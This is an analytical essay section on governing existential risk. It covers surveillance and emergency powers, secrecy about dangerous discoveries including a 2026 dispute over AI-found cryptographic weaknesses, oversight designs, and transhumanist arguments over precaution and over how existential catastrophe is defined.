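Ćirković argues that surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to control. He believes that repression turns people against humanity, so stricter policing would produce more people who want mass destruction, which would seem to justify even stricter policing. He proposes to break this cycle with programmes that draw such people back from extremism. He accepts that the Panopticon might still be necessary if the world is unlucky enough.

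Ćirković's main illustration is Liu Cixin's novel, but the heroine's chief ally in it is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not tyranny. The economist Alan Krueger and the political scientist David Laitin provide better evidence. They compared countries' records of international terrorism and found that the attackers came disproportionately from politically repressive countries. This fits the first part of Ćirković's argument, but most terrorists want political change, and very few want to end civilization. Aum Shinrikyo, which did hope for an apocalypse, recruited its scientists in democratic Japan.

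Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers would barely reduce the risk from easily made weapons. If so, doubling the number should barely raise the risk, and Ćirković's circle would have to multiply it many times over to raise the risk substantially. The circle would do the most harm under a government harsh enough to make enemies but too incompetent to catch them. Many real dictatorships are closer to this than to the Panopticon.

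### Response risk

Climate scientists count possible harm from responses to climate change as part of the total risk. Cremer and Kemp apply the same idea to existential risk. They use "response risk" to mean the danger that measures against a catastrophe will do more harm than good. They are particularly worried about the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use a threat to take emergency powers and then keep them. Human extinction is the largest threat anyone can name, so governments could use it to justify the most extreme powers.

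Cremer and Kemp note that emergency rule became normal before the Roman Republic turned into an empire and before the Nazis took over Weimar Germany. They also cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its provisions later supported a surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Nuclear weapons are their closest precedent for an existential threat. Fear of a sudden attack led the United States to give the president alone the power to start a nuclear war. It also led to unprecedented military secrecy, which weakened democratic control but may have done little to stop the bomb from spreading.

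These examples show that emergency powers can outlast an emergency, but not how often they do, because Cremer and Kemp chose cases that went badly. During the Second World War, the British government postponed elections and detained people without trial, but it held an election in 1945, lost and left office. Britons still had to carry identity cards until 1952. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. That might mean such powers do harm, or that badly run governments are quicker to use them.

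The record of mass surveillance in preventing terrorism in the United States is mixed, though some say there is little or no evidence that it has worked. In 2014 an official American watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, found no case in which the bulk collection of telephone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the country. But the board judged another programme valuable, the one behind much of what Snowden revealed. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, so a democracy can sometimes take such powers back.

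Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to let the public decide which risks are worth taking. They suggest surveys, citizens' assemblies and a wider range of researchers, and they want ordinary citizens to approve any policy before it takes effect. They rely partly on theoretical work in which varied groups solve problems better than uniform groups of more able individuals. They also note that democracies rarely suffer famines and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments. Where a technology is dangerous, they would rather consider a ban than build a system to watch everyone who might misuse it. They cite the 1976 treaty against altering the weather as a weapon of war, which seems to have discouraged further research.

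One could reply that democracies also overreact. The US Senate, for example, passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. Cremer and Kemp could answer that a hurried vote is not the careful deliberation they have in mind, but emergencies tend to produce hurried votes. Another reply is that the public is not always cautious. In a 2015 survey experiment, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a clear majority of Americans would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon to save 20,000 American soldiers.

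A ban also carries response risk. If five people in a garage could make a forbidden virus, a ban would have little effect without surveillance of places as small as garages. Bans are an alternative to surveillance only where the forbidden work is large or easy to see, as with weapons tests and most weather modification.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, suggest a different safeguard against extreme measures. They argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on the value of the distant future, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They find that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, and that it would reject a measure whose costs to living people exceed its benefits to them. Applying this test is more practical than convening a worldwide assembly, though someone still has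 to assign a monetary value to lost freedom.

### Dangerous knowledge and unverifiable secrets

Publishing a list of the most dangerous experiments could help attackers, but keeping it secret would prevent outside scientists from correcting it. Ćirković's map of technologies raises the same dilemma. Secrecy also prevents a citizens' assembly from weighing dangers that its members are not allowed to hear about, and leaves the public unable to tell whether a claimed threat is real or an excuse.

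Keeping a secret is hard, too, when many groups know the same thing. Suppose that *n* groups have each made a dangerous discovery and that each independently has a probability *p* of deciding that publication is harmless. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of disclosing dangerous information, the chance that at least one will do so is about 65 percent, even though every group probably favours silence. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious group decides for everyone. Attempts at secrecy can also attract attention. When scientists argued publicly over whether to publish certain bird flu experiments, the controversy probably made the results better known than quiet publication would have.

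Secrecy also does political harm. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland published details of how the hydrogen bomb worked, over the objections of the American government. He argued that letting a few experts declare subjects off limits protected the people who built the weapons from public scrutiny. His argument also applies to anyone who monitors other technologies in secret.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

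The same choice about what to publish arose recently in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, although a failure of encryption would not end humanity.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that was not yet in use (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), outsiders can verify a complete attack of this kind very easily by running the code and checking whether it recovers secret keys.

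The companies handled their next discoveries differently. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that they had been talking privately with the government since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

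The New York Times then reported on December 3 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. According to a summary of the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei says that it is unclear whether every company complied, and that some officials feared China might steal the results. The agency has since objected to the reports and denied that it is slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

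On December 5 the two companies confirmed part of the story but did not announce a pause. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and agreed to consult it on "what to disclose and when". They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

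The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the companies did not name any affected algorithm and will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot resolve a contradiction between two official warnings from December 2. One, from three federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat, while the other, from the NSA alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled financial markets.

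Withholding the details was still reasonable, because people can protect themselves by switching to the newer standards, which doesn't require knowing the details. The two companies plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027. A warning is much safer to publish when a remedy comes with it. If the discovery were a way to make a deadly virus and no vaccine existed, even a vague warning might help attackers more than defenders.

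The companies could also offer better evidence without publishing their methods. For example, outsiders could create a new secret key and ask a company to recover it. Recovering the key would prove that the attack worked without revealing how, although it would reveal which system was weak. The test would not be possible if the weakness is still only theoretical.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If they spread, a pause would mainly keep defenders ignorant. Attempts to break a system also strengthen it, because designers can replace whatever fails. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges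 Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) adds that she sees the findings as a reason to build defences that people can change quickly, not as evidence that current encryption is failing.

Her argument is strong for cryptography, where a replacement already exists and installing it mostly takes time and money. It is weaker for biology, because finding out how to make a virus deadlier does not produce a vaccine, and people cannot replace their immune systems.

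VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the government has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers the handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. He may be right, but hardly anyone outside the process could tell if officials blocked a harmless model or approved a dangerous one.

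### Narrower designs

Most proposals for oversight are much less intrusive than the Panopticon. They would cover only a scarce material, a kind of laboratory or a profession.

| Design | Who comes under watch | Dangers it covers best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech Panopticon | Everyone, all the time | Attacks by individuals and small groups | Wars between states; abuse by the watchers |
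| Tracking materials and equipment | Buyers and sellers | Weapons that need something scarce | Weapons made from common materials |
| Licences and laboratory checks | Specialists in risky fields | Theft, carelessness and some insiders | Unlicensed work and lax countries |
| Self-governance by scientists | Scientists, by their colleagues | Accidents in open research | Secret programmes and deliberate misuse |
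| Soft law | Organisations that agree to take part | Fast-changing, moderate risks | Anyone who refuses |

If a weapon requires something scarce, tracking that item is the least intrusive way to stop an attacker. Bostrom would like a few closely watched suppliers to provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that laboratories no longer buy their own machines. Customers would lose some privacy over their orders but none at home. However, the suppliers would gain great commercial power, and the arrangement would fail if people learned to build the machines cheaply.

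Licences and background checks address a different danger, that someone who already has access will misuse it. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory that worked on defences against anthrax. American institutions must now assess the suitability of staff who handle the most dangerous organisms. Bostrom argues that a bad actor can move to a country with laxer rules, and that the rules concentrate on samples of organisms when the greater danger increasingly lies in information and techniques.

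Scientists sometimes restrain themselves before any government acts. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes how the biologist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked other scientists in 1974 to postpone some gene-splicing experiments, although nobody had shown that the experiments were harmful. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. At Asilomar the following year, scientists agreed to match the strictness of laboratory precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, and governments later based their rules on this principle.

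Asilomar also shows the limits of self-governance. About 150 molecular biologists attended, but only one bioethicist, and the organisers left biological warfare off the agenda in the same decade that the Soviet Union was expanding its secret weapons programme. Self-governance works well on people who share a profession's aims and want its respect, but it does little to stop those who mean to do harm. Sundaram argues that training, funding rules and research culture shape a technology long before a regulator sees it, and that people who worry about existential risk neglect these influences. She does not offer self-governance as a replacement for law.

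Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, makes a broader case for "soft law". He means informal arrangements such as industry standards, codes of conduct and agreed guidelines, which governments cannot enforce as they enforce statutes. A committee can revise a guideline in months, while a legislature may take years to amend an act. Soft law also creates no new police powers, so it carries little risk of tyranny. Its drawback is that companies can weaken their own commitments, as Anthropic was free to do with its voluntary policy.

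Thierer accepts that genuine threats to human survival need binding rules, not just soft law. He wants people to reserve the word "existential" for dangers to humanity's existence, and complains that commentators apply it to almost every new technology. His usage is narrower than Bostrom's definition, but it would help limit response risk, since a government could not claim exceptional powers over social media by calling it an existential threat.

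The narrower designs can also work together. For example, a supplier might check an order, a licence might identify the customer, and a colleague might report an odd experiment. An attacker would have to get past all three, while most people would never be monitored. This works only if dangerous work requires rare materials, skills or equipment. If someone discovered a weapon as simple as the hypothetical one Bostrom describes, made from glass, metal and a battery, none of these checks would detect a person building it at home.

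## How transhumanists argue for and against precaution

Nick Bostrom, who imagined both the glass-and-battery bomb and the surveillance that might stop it, also helped found the modern transhumanist movement. In 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce set up the World Transhumanist Association, whose members hoped to use technology against ageing, disease and the limits of human intelligence. His 2002 paper defining existential risk appeared in a journal that transhumanists had started. Some other transhumanists reject his caution, while critics of the movement think worry about existential risk is itself a product of transhumanist values.

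### Why transhumanists began to study extinction

The technologies that transhumanists hoped for were often the ones that seemed most likely to kill everyone. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential risk studies, gives the example of gene editing, which might reverse ageing but could also help someone make an unnaturally dangerous germ. People who spent the 1990s working out how advanced machines could help humanity gradually saw that the same machines could also harm it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, founded an institute to hasten the arrival of superintelligent machines and within a few years turned it to studying their dangers.

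Transhumanists also thought that humanity had more to lose. Someone who expects very long lives and settlements around other stars will count their loss as part of the harm of extinction, as Bostrom did in *Astronomical Waste*. Joy's proposal to give up the dangerous research would have meant giving up those hopes too, so transhumanists looked for ways to develop the technologies safely. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, an essay on how transhumanists picture the future, finds ideas within the movement ranging from utopias to warnings of catastrophe.

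Concern about extinction is much older than transhumanism. Beard and Torres trace it to writers such as Mary Shelley, whose 1826 novel *The Last Man* describes a plague that leaves one survivor. After 1945 the most prominent warnings came from scientists. In 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a study of how soot from a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Sagan also calculated that some 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years on Earth, so he could appeal to the number of future people without mentioning posthumans. Bostrom's contribution was to treat all such dangers as one subject and define them by humanity's lost potential rather than the number of deaths.

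### The Transhumanist Declaration

Transhumanists wrote this concern into their movement's best-known statement of principles, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). The declaration, written by 22 people including Bostrom and Max More, begins with the possibility of overcoming ageing, suffering and "our confinement to planet Earth". Others revised it over the years, and Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, adopted the current version in 2009.

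The Transhumanist Declaration acknowledges in the third of its eight clauses that new technologies bring serious risks, especially through misuse, that some realistic scenarios end in the loss of everything people value, and that "not all change is progress". The fourth clause calls for research into these prospects, forums where people can discuss them, and "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". This comes close to a request for monitoring and oversight, but it doesn't specify who should have the authority. The fifth clause lists reducing existential risks as an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding, along with health, the relief of suffering and better foresight. The sixth calls for policymakers to take both opportunities and risks seriously, respect individual rights and consider future generations.

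The eighth clause favours wide personal choice about enhancement, and the declaration has no rule for cases where its clauses conflict. For example, someone might learn how to build a pathogen from research on a treatment that many people want. More and Bostrom could both sign the text partly because it does not settle who bears the burden of proof. A 2002 version stated the tension more openly, calling it tragic to lose the benefits of technology through needless prohibitions and also tragic if intelligent life died out in a technological disaster.

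### Recklessness and permanent bans as existential risks

Bostrom classed both tragedies as existential risks because he counted permanent stagnation as a catastrophe. In 2002 he used "crunches" for outcomes in which human life continues but can never develop into what he called posthumanity. One of his examples is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make its ban on progress permanent. He concluded that humanity had no chance of avoiding an existential disaster without technology, and acknowledged that this followed from his definition.

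He thought a crunch was much less likely than a sudden extinction, and that it would be a mistake to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent.

Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, a fatal experiment and a permanent ban both count as failures, but a pause does not. But in 2002 he noted that many people now alive would like to become posthuman themselves. If a future is desirable only when it includes them, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be an existential disaster. He left that question open and returned to the interests of living people in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

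Bostrom imagined that a laboratory had built a molecular assembler and that destructive replicators would be much easier to make than defences against them. He argued that countries should then restrict assemblers under a thorough monitoring programme, and that if one country still refused to join after every attempt at persuasion, the others might have to use force against it. *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* suggests that it would contravene transhumanist ideology ever to conclude that the dangers outweigh the benefits. Bostrom's example shows that a transhumanist can conclude this about a particular technology, at least until a defence exists, though he has not concluded it about the movement's programme as a whole.

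Counting a permanent ban as a catastrophe usefully corrects the assumption that bans do no harm. But few bans are permanent, since a later government can repeal them. The existential danger comes from a power strong enough to prevent repeal. A treaty that lapses after twenty years unless its members renew it carries very little of that danger.

### More's proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organization, wanted a rule that would protect innovation. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he credits much of the idea to a 2004 conference whose speakers included Kurzweil. The 2005 revision says it has nine rules but lists ten. Five mostly describe good procedure: be objective, consider every alternative, listen to everyone affected, keep methods simple, and judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones. The other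 five are more directly relevant to threats to human survival.

| Rule | What it requires | Effect on a warning about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Whoever proposes a restriction must prove the need for it | Makes early restraint harder |
| Triage | Proven threats come before hypothetical ones | Puts the warning behind ordinary dangers |
| Proportionality | Restrict only if both the probability and the severity are significant | Excludes very unlikely disasters |
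| Prioritization | Immediate and more certain threats come first, but so do irreversible ones | Works in both directions |
| Renewal | Each decision includes a trigger for reviewing it later | Works against permanent bans |

Max More objects that the precautionary principle assumes the worst about a new technology but assumes that refusing it does no harm. He points out that richer countries tend to be healthier, so a rule that slows economic growth can lead to deaths. He prefers the common law, which makes people pay for the harm they cause in proportion to how foreseeable it was. He also thinks societies learn by acting. If people had applied the precautionary principle widely in the past, he argues, there would have been no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

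These arguments are reasonable for a new pesticide but much weaker for a threat to everyone, because nobody can collect damages after extinction. A danger of extinction also can never become a "known and proven" threat in the ordinary sense, so strict triage would have given mirror bacteria the lowest priority until somebody made them. Max More's demand for equal treatment of natural and technological risks may not help his side either, because Ord rates unforeseen human-made risks far above all natural ones.

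The burden of proof also benefits some people and harms others. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observe that how much people want to know before anyone acts often depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Companies that extract fossil fuels profit from acting early and bear only part of the harm from contamination, while people who may lose clean water have reason to wait.

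More does allow for monitoring. He concludes that society should let a thousand flowers bloom but "inspect the flowers for signs of infestation and weed as necessary". He asks for outside review and for people who argue the opposing case, much as the organizers of the 2020 bioengineering scan did. He mainly objects to restraint before signs of danger appear, so his approach depends on whether signs of a fatal danger would appear in time.

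### Fuller's defence of risk-taking

The sociologist Steve Fuller goes further than More and wants the state to encourage people to take risks. David and Meredith, in *The Proactionary Imperative*, summarize the book he wrote with Veronika Lipinska as complaining that precaution places protection from harm above the benefits of risky experiments. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, Fuller (2014) argues that today's societies owe a debt to ancestors who ran dangerous and sometimes violent experiments. He thinks these societies should take comparable risks but do more to monitor and publicize the consequences and to compensate the people harmed. In *The Proactionary Principle*, Fuller discusses a plan for research ships outside territorial waters, where vetted volunteers could join experiments that ordinary institutions would refuse. He insists that all the results, good or bad, become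 public.

This is a serious proposal for experiments that endanger only volunteers, and it would produce more knowledge than a ban. But consent and compensation both fail when the danger can leave the ship, because volunteers can't accept a risk of infection on behalf of the rest of humanity.

Fuller has also criticized Bostrom directly, in a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom founded with the sociologist James Hughes. Fuller called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat instead of an opportunity. Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist and futurist, who planned for life after a nuclear war. He claims that preparations for such disasters produced inventions, including the internet, that were valuable even though the disasters never came.

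In a second IEET essay, from 2016, he doubts both that humans are powerful enough to make a weapon that kills everybody and that they are too weak to recover from their mistakes. He suggests designing societies, like tools, to be easy to repair, so that survivors could cope with unforeseen disasters. He also suggests asking the public which features of human life they would most want to restore.

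Planning for recovery makes sense because it would help after many disasters that were not prevented. But as a reason to worry less, the argument is circular, because only survivors can recover. In Kahn's scenarios, 25 to 50 percent of humanity died, which would be 2 to 4 billion people today. Most people would want to prevent that even if the survivors became more inventive. The story about the internet is also partly legend. An engineer at Kahn's institute, RAND, designed a network that could survive a nuclear attack, but the Defense Department built the forerunner of the internet mainly so that researchers could share scarce computers.

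### Technoprogressives and public oversight

Technoprogressives are transhumanists who think that new technologies will help most people only under democratic control. At a 2014 meeting in Paris, Hughes, the London futurist David Wood and others drafted a joint declaration, which appears in IEET's *What is Technoprogressivism?* (2015). They call the world "unacceptably unequal and dangerous" and want strong societies to regulate new technologies well and make them available to everyone. They ask for faster drug approval, more public research on ageing, and international cooperation against natural and human-made threats. They also promise to work with movements that try to reduce existential risks.

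The signatories include Fuller and Ćirković, who disagree considerably about how much humanity should fear its inventions. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes transhumanism as schismatic and notes that Bostrom and Kurzweil contradict central parts of More's philosophy. The signatures suggest that the divisions are less clear-cut, since people can agree on broad public aims and still disagree about when to stop an experiment.

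Wood has since proposed more definite rules in *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026), published on his blog dw2. He argues that caution should increase with the scale, irreversibility and uncertainty of the possible harm, and he rejects both "move fast and break things" and "ban anything uncertain". When uncertainty is high, he prefers measures that people can monitor, correct, halt or reverse. If a plausible failure could do irreversible harm to civilization, he would require developers to show that the technology is safe. For the most dangerous technologies, they would have to do so at the design stage, because an engineered germ or a hostile AI might escape during testing.

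This reverses More's burden of proof for a small class of technologies and leaves it roughly where More wants it for the rest. Wood also sets an exceptionally high burden for any concentration of power that people could not later undo, which would count against a permanent system of mass surveillance. His rules seem the most workable of the transhumanist proposals because he applies the strictest one to the step that nobody can undo. They still require somebody to decide which failures are plausible. Wood wants competent experts, protected whistleblowers and published forecasts that people can later check, but such forecasts will be of little use for extinction.

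### Moral enhancement and less privacy

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu defend human enhancement in general but fear making people smarter before making them more moral. Their argument, first published in 2008 and expanded in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), starts from the claim that harming people is much easier than helping them to the same degree. Almost any driver could kill several pedestrians, for example, but very few will have the chance to save as many. Science increases people's power both to harm and to help, and it may soon let small groups kill millions. Smarter people would speed up science and so make this possible sooner.

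Persson and Savulescu argue that human moral instincts evolved in small groups, and that people care about their relatives and neighbours, feel little for strangers, and are more upset by harm they do than by harm they fail to prevent. They therefore want research into drugs or genetic changes that might strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, in addition to moral education. In 2008 they suggested that such treatments, if they were ever safe, should be compulsory, because the people who most needed them would be least willing to take them. They also argue that no moral right to privacy prevents a democracy from watching its citizens more closely to stop mass murder.

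The bioethicist John Harris replied that a person who cannot choose to do wrong is not free, and that reasoning is a better way to improve conduct than drugs. Persson and Savulescu answered that naturally kind people are no less free than selfish ones. A practical difficulty is that no such treatment exists. Persson and Savulescu mention oxytocin, a hormone that seemed to increase trust in some experiments. But other studies found that it made people favour their own group over outsiders, and many findings about it have been hard to repeat.

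Even a good moral enhancement treatment would do little against weapons that one person could use, if Bostrom is right that having fewer would-be destroyers barely reduces that risk. Moral enhancement is better suited to dangers such as climate change, where billions of people each do a little harm and a modest increase in concern for strangers could add up. It also needs time, and the people who designed and ordered the treatment would have the same moral limits as everyone else.

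### Enhancement as the danger

Francis Fukuyama and Leon Kass consider human enhancement dangerous even if it works as intended. In 2004, Fukuyama, an American political scientist, called transhumanism one of the world's most dangerous ideas. *Cosmos-politanism*, a study of transhumanist ideas about world order, groups him with the philosophers Jürgen Habermas, who feared for equality and autonomy, and Michael Sandel, who feared for certain virtues.

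In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama argues that equal rights depend on a human nature that everybody shares. If some people gave their children much greater intelligence or much longer lives, the enhanced might claim greater rights, and the rest might have no grounds to object. He also thinks human qualities are too entangled for anyone to remove the bad ones safely. For example, people without aggression might be unable to defend themselves, and people who never felt jealousy might never feel love. He wanted governments to ban only some uses of biotechnology, such as cloning to produce children, and to create regulators who could distinguish treatment from enhancement.

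Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, gives more weight to feeling. In a 1997 essay on cloning, he argued that disgust can express wisdom that people cannot put into words. He admitted that disgust is not an argument and that people have grown used to many things that once repelled them. He also argues that mortality gives human life its seriousness, so a cure for ageing would take away something valuable.

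In 2005, Bostrom replied to such arguments that democracies already give equal rights to people with very unequal abilities. He and Toby Ord proposed a test for people who oppose raising some human quality, such as intelligence. If they would also oppose lowering it, they should explain why the present level is best. The test is a fair challenge, though Fukuyama could answer that a large change in either direction would disrupt a balance that societies rely on.

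Kass's own record shows how hard it is to judge such warnings early. In 1971 he argued that fertilizing human eggs in the laboratory was unethical because nobody could rule out harm to the children. Doctors went ahead, and since 1978 the method has produced more than ten million babies, most of them healthy. If doctors had followed Kass's standard, they could never have collected this evidence against his objection. Similar evidence would not settle concerns about equality, because twenty years of healthy children would not show whether a divided society might follow.

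Bostrom and his opponents would both apply precaution to enhancement, but they fear different outcomes. Bostrom writes that permanently preventing a transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe. He also accepts that some transformations would be disastrous, for instance if machines with no conscious experience replaced humans. He cites Fukuyama and Kass among those likely to contest his judgments about transforming human nature. Monitoring based on Fukuyama's concerns would track successful enhancement products, while monitoring based on Bostrom's would track accidents, weapons and laws that nobody could repeal.

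### Whose values the definition contains

Cremer and Kemp argue that such judgments do not belong in a definition meant to represent humanity. They say the field's standard idea of existential risk rests on three beliefs. Transhumanism offers the hope of posthuman lives better than present ones. Total utilitarianism, which seeks the largest sum of well-being, gives a reason to want as many such lives as possible. Strong longtermism, which holds that effects in the distant future should often decide what people do now, gives that future priority over the present.

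Few people seem to hold all three views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 percent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. In another survey, of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2007, 90 percent were men. The second survey covered only members, so it doesn't show how many people share the association's hopes, and Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows how the wider public would answer. One indication comes from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, in which 38 percent of Americans said they would want medical treatment that let them live to 120 and 56 percent said they would not.

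Their most effective example is a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction through nuclear war. Few people would agree. Bostrom also describes the classes of existential catastrophe as "of comparable seriousness", which weakens the reply that two things in the same category can differ in how bad they are.

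Ord's later definition of existential risk refers only to humanity's long-term potential, without naming an ideal. He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect for a long time on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot protect their potential before deciding what it is. For example, a transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat to that potential, while others see it as a way to protect it.

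Bostrom's best response is that if people don't know what is ultimately valuable, they should keep their options open, and extinction closes all of them. He also lists reasons that don't depend on utilitarian calculations. The philosopher Robert Adams described humanity's future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty, and many religions would condemn the destruction of God's creation. Cremer and Kemp accept that most moral views oppose extinction but deny that these views support a duty to reach technological maturity. They seem right on the second point. Keeping options open is a reason to avoid permanent changes to human nature as well as permanent bans.

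Public opinion about extinction also depends on how researchers ask. In a 2019 study, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter saw a greater difference between the two catastrophes than between peace and the first catastrophe. When the researchers added that survivors would build an extremely good future, about three quarters did. Most people in the study thought extinction was bad and worth preventing, but they did not all share the reason Bostrom considers most important.

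### What the origin of an idea can show

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces both the ambition to build artificial general intelligence and the fear that it will kill everyone to one cluster of seven ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism (More's version of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres connect the cluster to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They argue that the promised utopia and the predicted apocalypse both distract people from harms that AI companies already cause, such as discrimination and concentrated power. Torres, who co-wrote the history of the field with Beard, called themselves a transhumanist for about a decade before turning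 against the movement.

One precautionary argument is that engineers should build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can test the safety of a machine meant to do everything. This position is stricter than many people who worry about extinction would accept.

Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 that the acronym lumps together movements that disagree with each other and makes them sound almost like a conspiracy. The movements do share members and funding, but some members want to accelerate AI and others want to stop it. Torres has called this a "family dispute", but it is the main question for anyone deciding whether to allow a training run. Some prominent warnings also come from outside these movements. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent modern AI, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

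Concern about human extinction also arose outside the eugenics movement. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against Extinction* criticises a well-known history of ideas about extinction for never mentioning eugenics, although human extinction was a favourite theme of the eugenics movement. The omission is a fault, but Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, her novel about human extinction, 57 years before Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics". The biologist Hermann Muller is a harder case for both sides. He won a Nobel Prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations, and he signed the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein against nuclear weapons. He also campaigned for selective breeding through sperm banks, but that does not weaken the evidence that radiation is harmful.

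An argument with a bad origin can still have a true conclusion, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that being unrepresentative does not make a view wrong. But origins matter when deciding how much weight to give opinions that nobody can check, and most estimates of extinction risk rest on judgment. If twenty people learned to think about the subject from the same books and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty people who reached the same figure independently. A movement's hopes may also affect which dangers its members study. Cremer and Kemp suspect that researchers have preferred AI to climate change partly because it offers a more complete story about how everyone might die. The right response is to look for evidence and estimates from people who do not share those hopes.

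### If existential risk means extinction alone

Cremer and Kemp recommend studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are good. The case for monitoring still holds under this separation, because its main premises concern disasters that leave no second chance, technologies that develop suddenly, and the spread of dangerous knowledge, not posthumans.

The expected-value case for monitoring can also be made without counting future generations. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 80 million lives. If monitoring and oversight removed a tenth of the risk, they would save 8 million lives in expectation, or about 100,000 for each of the 78 years between the tournament and 2100. Using the specialists' estimate of 6 percent, the figure would be about 600,000 a year,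 roughly as many as malaria kills now. Nobody has shown that monitoring could remove a tenth of the risk, but these figures would justify a considerable budget for finding out.

The definition matters much more when people compare monitoring with a permanent ban. The probabilities below are invented to show how.

| Policy | Extinction | Permanent stagnation or dictatorship | Chance of avoiding extinction | Chance of avoiding both |
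|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 10% | 1% | 90% | 89% |
| Monitoring, with power to pause | 6% | 2% | 94% | 92% |
| Permanent worldwide ban | 4% | 30% | 96% | 66% |

Monitoring is better than no restraint under either definition of existential catastrophe. If the definition includes stagnation and dictatorship, monitoring is also better than the ban. If it includes only extinction, the ban is better than monitoring, and worldwide surveillance might be too. This is awkward for Cremer and Kemp, whose worry about response risk is largely about such powers. People who adopt the narrow definition therefore have to count lost freedom and lost cures separately, as ordinary harms. This seems more honest than including them in the definition, because anyone can then see how much weight they receive and argue about it.

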